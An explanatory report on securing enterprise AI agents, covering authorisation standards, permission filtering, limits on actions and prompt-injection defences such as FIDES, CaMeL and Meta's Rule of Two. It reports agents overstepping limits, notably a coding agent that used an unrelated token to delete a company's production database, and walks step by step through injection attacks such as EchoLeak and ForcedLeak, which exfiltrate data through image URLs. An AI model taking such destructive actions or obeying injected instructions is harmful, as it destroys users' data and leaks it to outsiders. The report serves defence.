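### The state of the standards

Token exchange is an approved standard, but much of what else agents need is still in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, publishes working drafts that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

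**The Model Context Protocol** sets the rules that a firm is most likely to encounter first, because many connectors use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision of 28 July, makes authorisation optional. Connectors that support authorisation over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules, while those that run as local programs take their credentials from the computer's environment. A firm therefore can't tell from a vendor's claim to support the protocol whether the connector checks who is calling.

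Where the web rules apply, a connector must accept only tokens issued specifically for it, and it must not pass them on. An attacker who stole the agent's token for the customer-records connector therefore couldn't use it on the billing connector. But the rules don't cover how the billing connector gets access to the billing system itself. Kasselman and colleagues recommend another token exchange for that step. If the connector logs in through a shared service account instead, the agent's narrow token protects much less than it appears to.

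The protocol also lets an agent's permissions grow as it works. If a token doesn't cover an operation, the connector can refuse and name the missing permission. The harness then requests a new token that combines that permission with the ones it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access halfway through a task. But an agent that keeps one session open all day may be able to post credits long after the dispute that required them, so the dispute agent should start each case with a new token that has minimal permissions.

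An agent with several connectors may deal with several authorisation servers, and an attacker could try to pass one off as another. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July revision requires software to check the issuer's identity whenever the response to an authorisation request includes it.

**Cross-app access** lets a company approve connectors centrally. Under the Model Context Protocol's standard rules, each employee has to approve each connector, so 20 representatives with four connectors each would face 80 approval screens in total (illustrative figures). The protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which the project declared stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. Once an administrator allows the disputes team to use the billing connector, its members find the connector ready when they log in.

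*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes the underlying exchange. The identity provider issues a signed grant that names the user, the requesting application and the authorisation server that should receive it. The application presents the grant to that server, which applies its own policy and issues the access token. Billing's authorisation server can therefore still refuse a request that the identity provider has allowed.

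Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic built it into Claude. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes one customer that has set up 2,000 employees this way. Support elsewhere is uneven. The project lists Atlassian, which makes workplace software, as an adopter, but Atlassian has described its support as a private beta.

Central control gives the firm one place to withdraw access when somebody leaves, and it stops employees from connecting a personal account by mistake. But one wrong group setting can open a system to a whole team, with no approval screen where an employee might notice the error. Cross-app access works on behalf of a signed-in user, so it suits an agent that a representative has asked for help, but not one that starts on its own overnight with no user signed in.

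**The IETF draft on agent authentication**, by Kasselman and colleagues, shows how existing OAuth methods let an agent act for a user or for itself, and proposes no new protocol. It treats an agent as another piece of running software and gives it a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. The IETF's group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under a new name.

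Standards for recording who acted for whom are less settled. If a representative asks a coordinator to settle a dispute and the coordinator calls billing's agent, billing should be able to see all three parties. RFC 8693 has a field for the party that is acting, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that there is no consistent format for using it across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that although the field can hold a list of earlier actors, vendors have no shared rules for preserving or checking that list from one exchange to the next. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes letting a platform that hosts many agents for one customer give each agent a permanent identifier.

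| Subject | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Jones and colleagues | Approved by the IETF as a Proposed Standard |
| Connector authorisation | Model Context Protocol | Published revision of 28 July 2026, built on OAuth 2.1, which is itself a draft |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Model Context Protocol | Stable extension, built on the cross-app access draft |
| Cross-app access | Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft; version 04 had an expiry date of 22 November 2026 |
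| Agent authentication | Kasselman and colleagues | Working-group draft, replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims |
| Format for naming the acting party | McGuinness | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Chains of acting parties | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Identifiers for hosted agents | Carleton | Individual draft, August 2026 |

The firm can deploy either form without waiting for the drafts. Its embedded assistant can keep using the representative's session. Token exchange is settled enough for the dispute agent to use, provided each system's authorisation server supports it. A design with a coordinator and several agents is more likely to need rework, because the firm would have to invent its own way of recording the chain from the representative to billing and might have to replace it once the IETF agrees on one.

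## Limiting what the agent can read and change

A valid token lets the dispute agent into the billing system, but the firm still has to decide which invoices the agent may read and what it may change. Limits on reading matter even for an agent that changes no records. The firm can usually reverse a wrong credit, but it can't take back a customer's bank details once the agent has emailed them to a stranger.

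### Filtering search results by permission

When a representative asks a question, the software searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context. It must first remove any she isn't allowed to read. Once a payroll file is in the context, the only protection left is an instruction telling the model not to repeat it, which a cleverly worded question may get around.

One way to build the search is with a *central index*, which stores copies of every connected system's text and every document's permission list.

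1. The search software looks up which groups she belongs to, such as "disputes team" and "all staff".
2. It limits the search to documents whose copied permission list includes her or one of those groups.
3. It ranks what is left and passes the best passages to the model.

If the software picks the ten best matches before removing the ones the user can't open, the user may be left with only two, even if useful documents they could have read ranked eleventh or lower.

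The alternative is to send *live queries*. The harness passes the question to each system with a token issued for the representative, and each system searches its own data under its current permissions.

An index is fast and can rank documents from all the systems together, but its copy of the permissions is only as fresh as the last update. Suppose the index updates every midnight and a manager revokes the representative's access to the contracts folder at 10:00 a.m. The representative can still get answers from those contracts for another 14 hours. Live queries avoid this delay, but they are slower because the answer has to wait for the slowest system. The harness must also find a way to merge four lists that different search functions have ranked differently.

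A firm can also combine the two, using the index to find ten candidates and then checking with each source system whether the representative may still open them. Ten quick checks take less time than four full searches, and they happen before the model sees any text. Saved answers need the same check, because a summary that the agent wrote yesterday may contain text from a file the representative lost access to this morning.

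An embedded assistant mostly avoids the problem, because the host application searches its own data and applies its own permissions. But when the dispute agent works overnight under its own identity, there are no user permissions to filter by. The firm can filter by case instead, so the agent can read only the disputed account and the refund policy.

### Why a correct filter still exposes too much

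A filter enforces whatever permissions exist, including mistaken ones. Suppose a manager accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with "all staff" three years ago, and nobody has opened it because nobody knew it was there. If a representative asks the agent what team leaders earn, the search can find the file, and the filter will allow it because the representative has permission to read it.

Early users of Microsoft's Copilot had this problem. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at launch "staggering" and recalls the AI moving unchecked through SharePoint, where Microsoft 365 customers keep shared files.

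Workers often have more access than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions, and finds that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. The data come from vendors, as Oso sells authorisation software and its research partner, Cyera, sells data security. The sample comes from companies that already pay for tools to manage access, so unused access may be more common at other companies.

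The 96% measures unused permissions, not unopened files. Under Oso's definition, someone who may read 1,000 documents and opens one has used that permission in full. Measured by records, workers touched 9% of the data they could reach. Many of the unused permissions belong to people who never use the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action, and those workers left 83% of their permissions unused. The 83% figure is more useful to a firm considering delegated access, because its agent will work for people who do use the application.

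Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) adds detail on Salesforce, where two permissions override the normal rules on who can see what. "View All Data" lets users read all records, and "Modify All Data" also lets them change and delete those records. In most of the organisations, around 5% of users held administrative access, but in several the share approached 30%. If an agent searches on behalf of such a user, the filter removes nothing. Cyera's summary also gives figures of 13% for workers who can reach regulated data and 31% for those who can modify or delete it, which is impossible. Oso applies the 31% to sensitive data, which makes more sense.

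Even when permissions are set correctly, an agent can work out a secret from facts that aren't secret. Suppose a representative asks what is happening to the Leeds office. A lease in shared documents ends in June, customer records show that Leeds accounts move to Manchester in July, and someone has emailed all staff to ask for quotes from removal companies. She is allowed to read all three, and none of them mentions a closure, but the agent will put them together and tell her the office is closing. A filter that checks one document at a time can't prevent this. The firm can make it less likely by limiting what the agent can search for each task. For example, an agent settling a billing dispute doesn't need leases or staff announcements.

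### When a confidentiality label fails

Some firms also protect documents and emails by attaching a *sensitivity label*, such as "Confidential". A *data loss prevention* rule can then bar the AI from using labelled items, even when the user is allowed to open them.

Such a rule failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January. In a notice of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), the UK's National Health Service flagged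 the fault internally, and Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations it affected.

Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft's defence that its access controls had "remained intact", although Copilot had not behaved as intended. That is plausible, because people can normally open their own sent mail and drafts. But the customers had set up the DLP rule because they wanted more than access control. A user who asks for a project summary and forwards it to colleagues may not notice that one sentence came from a confidential legal memo.

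The article on the fault also describes a test that any firm can copy. The tester sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. The fix was already in place, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content, though even this reply confirms that the email exists. Testing only the inbox would have missed the January fault, so a firm could plant a harmless labelled item in every folder and system that its AI searches, then ask the AI about each one after every update.

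Labels protect data less well when an agent works across systems. If a representative pastes a paragraph from a labelled email into a case note, the note has no label, and customer records may come from a vendor whose software ignores Microsoft's labels. Many sensitive files never get a label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep files and emails already classified as sensitive out of Cowork's answers even without a label, with release estimated for January 2027. Restricted Content Discovery, a blunter option available today, hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, so it doesn't depend on anyone labelling each file.

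### Limits on actions

**A list of allowed tools** is the simplest limit on what an agent can change. The dispute agent needs five tools: one each to find an account, read invoices, read the refund policy, post a credit and send a reply. The billing system can also change bank details and delete invoices, but the firm has no reason to give the agent those operations. OpenAI likewise separates approving a service from approving each operation within it.

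Giving an agent a short list of tools makes it less capable, and Bechard and colleagues measured this loss. Their ServiceNow results exaggerate it because most tasks there had no suitable tool. The table gives totals for the study's three platforms, with ranges across four models where their results differ.

| Measure | Ready-made tools | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all 729 tasks | 32.9–39.2% | 72.7–78.7% |
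| Success on the 444 tasks for which tools existed | 51.6–60.0% | 72.7–78.8% |
| Tasks in which the agent tried to change something | 47.4% | 73.0% |
| Attempted changes that the platform refused | 2% | 31% |
| Read-only tasks in which the agent tried to change something | 2 of 466 | 9 of 465 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, and it still shows a gap of roughly 15 to 21 points. The ready-made tools often left out fields. For example, a tool for creating an incident might accept a handful of values when the platform accepts dozens. Similarly, the dispute agent couldn't correct a tax error if its credit tool had no tax field.

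Restricting the agent to ready-made tools doesn't reliably save money either. The tools cost less per attempt than the terminal with two of the models and more with the other two. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost per completed task, which accounts for failed attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this was $0.51 ÷ 0.329 ≈ $1.55 for the ready-made tools and $0.56 ÷ 0.727 ≈ $0.77 for the terminal. The tools were more expensive per completed task with three of the four models.

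In return, the firm gets fewer unwanted changes. One task asked only for the value of a token for a news feed, but agents on three of the four models tried to replace the token. Such cases were rare with either kind of access, and the counts are too small to give a dependable ratio. The counts are also based on the requests that agents sent, because the study did not compare the platforms' data before and after.

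On the 12 tasks where the agent worked around missing tools by writing and running its own script, the script had all the privileges of the agent's credential. Bechard and colleagues therefore treat the credential as the real point of control. This suggests giving the dispute agent a few flexible tools and a narrow credential. The credit tool should accept every field that a legitimate credit might need, and the credential behind it should permit only reading invoices and posting credits.

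**Separate roles for reading and writing** stop permissions from growing unnoticed. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to look things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more access than intended and moves on. If the dispute agent reads invoices under one role and posts credits under another, the firm can widen either role without changing the other. The agent also can't change anything while it is still investigating.

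**Rules on arguments** apply to the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the account, the invoice and the amount. The billing system could refuse any credit larger than the disputed charge on the invoice. A customer who was overcharged $90 could not then get a $900 credit, however convincing her email. A similar rule could allow replies only to the address on the account.

**Caps on amounts and rates** limit the damage from actions that every other rule allows. An agent stuck in a loop can post more credits in a minute than a representative would in a week, and each credit may look normal on its own.

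**Drafting before committing** means that the agent prepares a change and a separate step puts it into effect. For example, the software hosting company Railway has a feature called staged changes, which shows users a list of differences before anything goes live. Either code or a person can check the draft (the later section on approval covers how to choose between them). In both cases the system must commit exactly the draft that passed the check, so the agent must not be able to edit it afterwards.

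**Temporary extra rights** let an agent handle an unusual case that exceeds its normal limits. Suppose a customer was overcharged $450 and the agent may credit at most $200. A supervisor could let it post one credit of up to $450 on that invoice within the next 15 minutes. OpenAI prefers such time-limited grants to a permanent increase, and wants the agent to pause while it waits for one. The expiry has to be automatic because, as Microsoft warns, temporary access with no way to expire becomes permanent in practice.

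**Reversal** is for mistakes that get past the limits. Microsoft advises teams to practise undoing common failures, such as a faulty bulk change, just as they test other features. A firm can cancel a wrong credit with a matching charge, at least until the customer withdraws the money. It can't unsend an email, so the rules on email have to stop a wrong message before the agent sends it.

### Why the rules belong outside the model

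PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did on 24 April 2026. During a routine job in a test environment, the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

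PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for everything in the account. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours.

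Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the request carried a valid token and that the system treated it like any other request. Railway later recovered all the data.

Nobody disputes that a token made for web domains could delete a database. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. They may be talking about different kinds of limits. Most of the options Abdelwahab lists restrict a token to certain projects, whereas Crane wanted to restrict it to certain operations.

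PocketOS's written instructions told the agent never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Afterwards the agent listed the instructions it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the instruction did not prevent it. OpenAI distinguishes between enforced controls, such as a payment limit that a system applies, and advisory ones, such as a second model that recommends caution. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. An instruction in a prompt is also advisory.

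Railway also enforced a safeguard, but only for deletions made through its dashboard. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the person could change their mind. The agent used the programming interface, which erased the volume at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface.

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The practical reason is that a rule in the harness covers only requests that pass through that harness, while a rule in the billing system also covers agents added later, forgotten scripts and anyone with a stolen token.

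Some rules can't be enforced within the affected system because it lacks the necessary information. Billing can compare a credit with an invoice, but the email system can't check which customer a dispute concerns. A gateway between the agent and its systems can make both checks. It must be the agent's only route to those systems, which the firm can arrange by giving the credentials to the gateway and not to the agent. Bechard and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for terminal agents, in which a local proxy attaches the credential to each request and keeps a log.

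Embedded assistants need these limits too if they can do more than write drafts. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, a customer with the username johanstivenrengifo reported asking the platform's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent then deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. This is one person's unconfirmed report. Abdelwahab says the built-in agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review, so either the staging failed or didn't exist yet, or the customer approved a change without understanding it.

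### A policy for the dispute agent

The firm can now write a policy for the dispute agent. All its figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use only its five tools | Gateway | It can't change a customer's bank details |
| It may read only the account in dispute | Customer records and billing | It can't open another customer's invoices |
| A credit may not exceed the disputed charge | Billing | A $900 claim for a $90 charge fails |
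| Each disputed charge gets one automatic credit | Billing | A second complaint about the same $90 goes to a person |
| Credits up to $200 post automatically | Billing | $90 posts, $450 waits for a person |
| Automatic credits may not exceed $2,000 a day in total | Billing | Once a credit would pass the limit, it waits for a person |
| Replies go only to the address on the account | Gateway | An outsider can't redirect an account history |
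| Credits stay pending until the next morning | Billing | Staff can cancel an error they find that afternoon |

The daily cap does the most to limit the firm's losses. With only the $200 limit on single credits, an agent that got every case wrong could give away 50 × $200 = $10,000 in a day. The cap reduces that to $2,000. Without the cap, the firm would have to lower the limit on single credits to $2,000 ÷ 50 = $40 to get the same protection, and the agent could no longer settle the $90 dispute.

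The firm also has to check that the cap leaves room for legitimate credits. If each credit is $90, the agent can post 22 a day, for a total of $1,980. That is enough if 20 of the 50 disputes deserve a credit, but if 30 do, eight have to wait for a representative. If this happens every day, the firm should raise the cap, or staff will start approving the queued credits without reviewing them.

The cap should cover any 24-hour period, because if it resets at midnight, a faulty agent could post $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after. Billing must also check the total and post the credit as one operation. If the agent has already posted $1,900 and is handling two more $90 disputes at the same moment, billing might check both before posting either. Each would appear to bring the total to $1,990, but the real total would be $2,080. Without the rule of one credit per charge, the agent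 could also split a $600 refund into three $200 credits.

A troublemaker can also use up the cap. Ten false claims that each win a $200 credit would exhaust the day's allowance, and every honest customer after that would have to wait. That is better than losing $10,000, but reaching the cap by 9:30 in the morning is a warning sign. Treating the cap as a budget would also be a mistake, because if nobody checks the results, $2,000 a day comes to $40,000 over the month's 20 working days.

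The embedded assistant needs a much shorter policy. It may read the open case and the knowledge articles and write to the draft field. It needs no caps because it cannot spend anything. If an administrator lets it send replies, it also needs the rule about addresses.

### Actions that are permitted but outside the task

An agent can stay within every spending limit and still do something nobody asked for. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. OpenAI recommends giving the agent only the authority its task requires and having new commitments approved independently, so that routine invoices still go through without delay.

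A firm can turn part of that into an ordinary rule on a tool's arguments. If the payment tool requires the number of an invoice that someone has already approved, a renewal offer doesn't qualify because it has no such number. Software can apply this rule without determining whether a document is a contract.

The dispute agent could overstep in a similar way. Suppose it finds that the customer paid $90 twice because she has two subscriptions, and it decides to cancel one to prevent a third charge. Cancelling has no immediate cost to the firm, so no cap applies. But she may have bought the second subscription for her mother. The agent can't cancel it because none of its five tools cancels anything. The rule about disputed charges also prevents the agent from giving an angry customer a $150 goodwill credit, which the $200 limit would allow.

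Email is harder to control. The agent could post the correct $90 and then write that the firm won't raise her price next year, a promise the firm might have to honour. The email would use an allowed tool and the right address, and would involve no money. A rule that checks fields can't recognise a promise in free text. For routine disputes, the firm can have the agent fill in a standard letter so that it can't add a promise. When a case needs a letter in the agent's own words, a representative should read it before it goes out.

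## Stopping outside text from directing the agent

A standard letter keeps the dispute agent from making promises, but the agent must still read customers' messages, which can change what the agent does next.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. If a customer registers under the name "Delete All Invoices", the billing system stores the name and prints it on her letters. A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the firm's instructions, the representative's request and the customer's email into one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and the model works out its next words from the whole sequence. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a model treats an administrator's guidelines in almost the same way as any other input.

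The harness can mark where an email begins and ends, and developers can train a model to give marked text less weight. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but it may still follow them.

Billing disputes are an awkward case because the firm wants the customer's email to influence the agent. "Please refund the second $90" is a fair request but also an instruction from an outsider. The agent should look into the claim but ignore a demand for someone else's account history, though both may be in the same paragraph.

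An agent that follows a bad instruction can leak data only if it has all three conditions listed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The earlier count of disclosure paths used the same three conditions. Both leave out false credits, which require no external communication.

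### From an incoming email to a disclosure

Researchers at Aim Labs found a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the path of the data:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions meant for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and the outsider's email ends up in the same context as confidential documents.
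3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the confidential details.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the outsider's server.

The employee never clicked on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and a browser rule against loading content from unapproved sites. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete leak of data from a production system. Willison lists similar reports about ChatGPT and other products going back to April 2023, so whether it was the first depends on what counts as such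 a case.

In this attack, data left through the window that displayed Copilot's answer, even though Copilot could not send email. A read-only search tool therefore counts as having no disclosure paths only if the software that displays its answers loads nothing from outside.

A similar fault turned up in Copilot Cowork in May 2026. Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Willison explains that these emails could include external images, so data could leak when the user opened a message. That data could include download links for the user's files that worked without a login.

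An AI product confined to one application can have the same problem. Salesforce's Agentforce runs AI agents on a company's customer records, and many companies use a Salesforce feature that turns submissions to a form on their public website into sales leads. In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack in which an outsider wrote instructions into that form. When an employee later asked the AI about the lead, it put other leads' email addresses into the URL of an image. Salesforce let its pages load images only from a list of approved sites, but one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted sites.

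An embedded assistant is therefore exposed whenever outsiders can write into its application, as they nearly always can in customer service. The invented firm's assistant reads a customer's message every time it drafts a reply. The representative who checks the draft would catch a strange sentence, but not an image request that the software makes as the draft opens. The firm should show drafts as plain text, with no outside images.

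Lists of approved destinations failed in several of these cases. EchoLeak sent its request through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's rules permitted. In January 2026, researchers showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's service was on the list. When a firm approves a destination, it should ask who else can receive data there and check again when domains expire.

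### Menus, fixed plans and shorter contexts

If a model can't reliably ignore outside text, the software around it can limit what that text can make the agent do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Their patterns make the agent less flexible in exchange for this protection. They argue from ten case studies and don't measure how many tasks each pattern stops an agent from completing, so the figures below come from other work.

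The simplest pattern is a fixed menu. The model translates a request into one of a few actions that developers wrote beforehand, and it never sees the results. A customer service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the last order or point to the password settings. Text hidden in the order data can't affect the model, because the model doesn't read the data. A customer can still make it pick the wrong action, but every action is safe for that customer to use. The pattern can't handle requests the developers didn't foresee or tasks where the model has to read what it finds. It suits an embedded assistant that customers talk to directly.

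In a second pattern, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything from outside. An agent asked to send today's schedule to the boss commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing one named address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, but it can change what the email says. The steps also need to be chosen carefully, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, a plan containing only "find files" and "move files" would still let an attacker move sensitive files to a public folder. Like a fixed workflow, a fixed plan doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

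Removing text from the model's context once it has been used helps when the person making the request may be the attacker. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply, so the instruction can't affect the quote. The reply also can't address anything else the customer wrote, so this method works well for looking up prices but poorly for handling complaints.

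### A separate model to read untrusted text

Many tasks require a system to read outside text and act on it. In a design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and uses the tools but never sees outside text. A second, quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. The system stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents.

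For example, the planner might request the email address in a document and then address a message to the variable that holds it. Ordinary software replaces the variable with its value just before the message is sent. An attacker who manipulates the quarantined model can supply a false address or a misleading summary, but can't make the planner call another tool.

The separation is stronger when the quarantined model can give only a few answers. To find this month's invoices among 200 files, a firm could run a separate copy of the model on each file and accept only yes or no. The most a malicious file could do is be wrongly counted as an invoice. If the quarantined model instead writes free text, such as a draft reply, that text could contain private details from its context or instructions aimed at the next AI that reads it.

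### Tracking where data came from

None of these patterns keeps a record of whether a value came from an invoice or from a stranger. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One says whether an outsider could have tampered with it, and the other says who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces gets the stricter label:

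trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers of a summary = readers of document 1 ∩ readers of document 2

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may receive a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy permits a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and permits a message only if all its recipients may read the contents.

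In the $90 dispute, the invoices are trusted and the customer's email isn't. If the model reads both and then decides to post a credit, the decision is untrusted and the software blocks it, even though the customer is honest. FIDES can avoid some of these refusals by keeping the email in a variable and having a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about it. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a firm can reasonably write a policy that accepts the answer.

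Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With the policy checks on, none of the attacks they tried led to a forbidden action. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without attacks. The agent in the middle column can pass untrusted results along but never read them, so its score approximates that of an agent that fixes its plan before reading any.

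| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no protection | Untrusted results always hidden | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 43.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 57.4% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 38.1% | 47.6% |

Banking tasks are the closest to billing disputes, and FIDES lost nearly half of them. Many ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as making a payment, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

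The labels also don't prevent the agent from making its own errors of judgment. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious by the amount alone, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the agent.

*CaMeL* is the best-known system of this type. When Google DeepMind unveiled it, Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that it looked like "an important advance". The planner writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any outside text. An interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) calls the tools, sends untrusted text to a quarantined model and tags each value with its origin. At each tool call, policies determine whether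 the tool may receive the tagged values. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. That value may still determine which branch of the program runs, but the injection can't add a new branch.

Because the program has to handle every situation in advance, agents using CaMeL complete fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in a setup where a coordinator passes work to specialist agents. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs had no security policies switched on, so the drop comes from planning without seeing the data, and policies could lower success further. In some failures, a specialist couldn't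 find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program carried on because it had no check for this. CaMeL was also significantly slower than filters in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write long programs.

### When one agent hands work to another

CaMeL's guarantee covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled it as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

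The same thing could happen if the invented firm had a coordinator that pasted the customer's email into a message to billing's agent saying "Please handle this complaint". The fix is to give each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and have software refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool. Compared with protecting each agent individually, this lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Reid and colleagues recommended structured handoffs to prevent misunderstandings, and here they also stop attacks. However, the current interpreter can miss some cases where untrusted data affects a value without being copied into it.

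### Fewer approvals in exchange for fewer tasks

The losses in these studies look worse than they are for a firm that would otherwise have a person approve every payment. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that the usual comparison is between a protected agent working alone and an unprotected one that would need constant supervision to be safe, so they counted approvals instead. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action broke a policy. When nobody was available to give approval, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks and FIDES finished 50.1%.

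They also built a planner that knows the policies in advance, which raised the last figure to 59.1%. It can ask a person to vouch for a piece of data instead of for each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval of the email replaces ten separate approvals. However, the person needs to read the whole email, because approving it makes every job in it trusted, including any they overlooked.

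### Meta's Rule of Two

A firm that buys its agent from a vendor may be unable to install an interpreter or label its data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that needs neither. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes data or communicates externally

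An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, and a new session must start with an empty context. The rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because C includes changing data, so it covers the false credit as well as the leak.

The embedded assistant has properties A and B, and stays within the rule as long as a representative sends every reply and the screen loads nothing from outside. The dispute agent has all three properties, so under the rule it could not settle disputes by itself overnight. Meta admits that such background work is hard to fit within the rule, and gives no figures for how much work the rule prevents. It also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user approves a request without reading it. The rule also does not cover ordinary mistakes.

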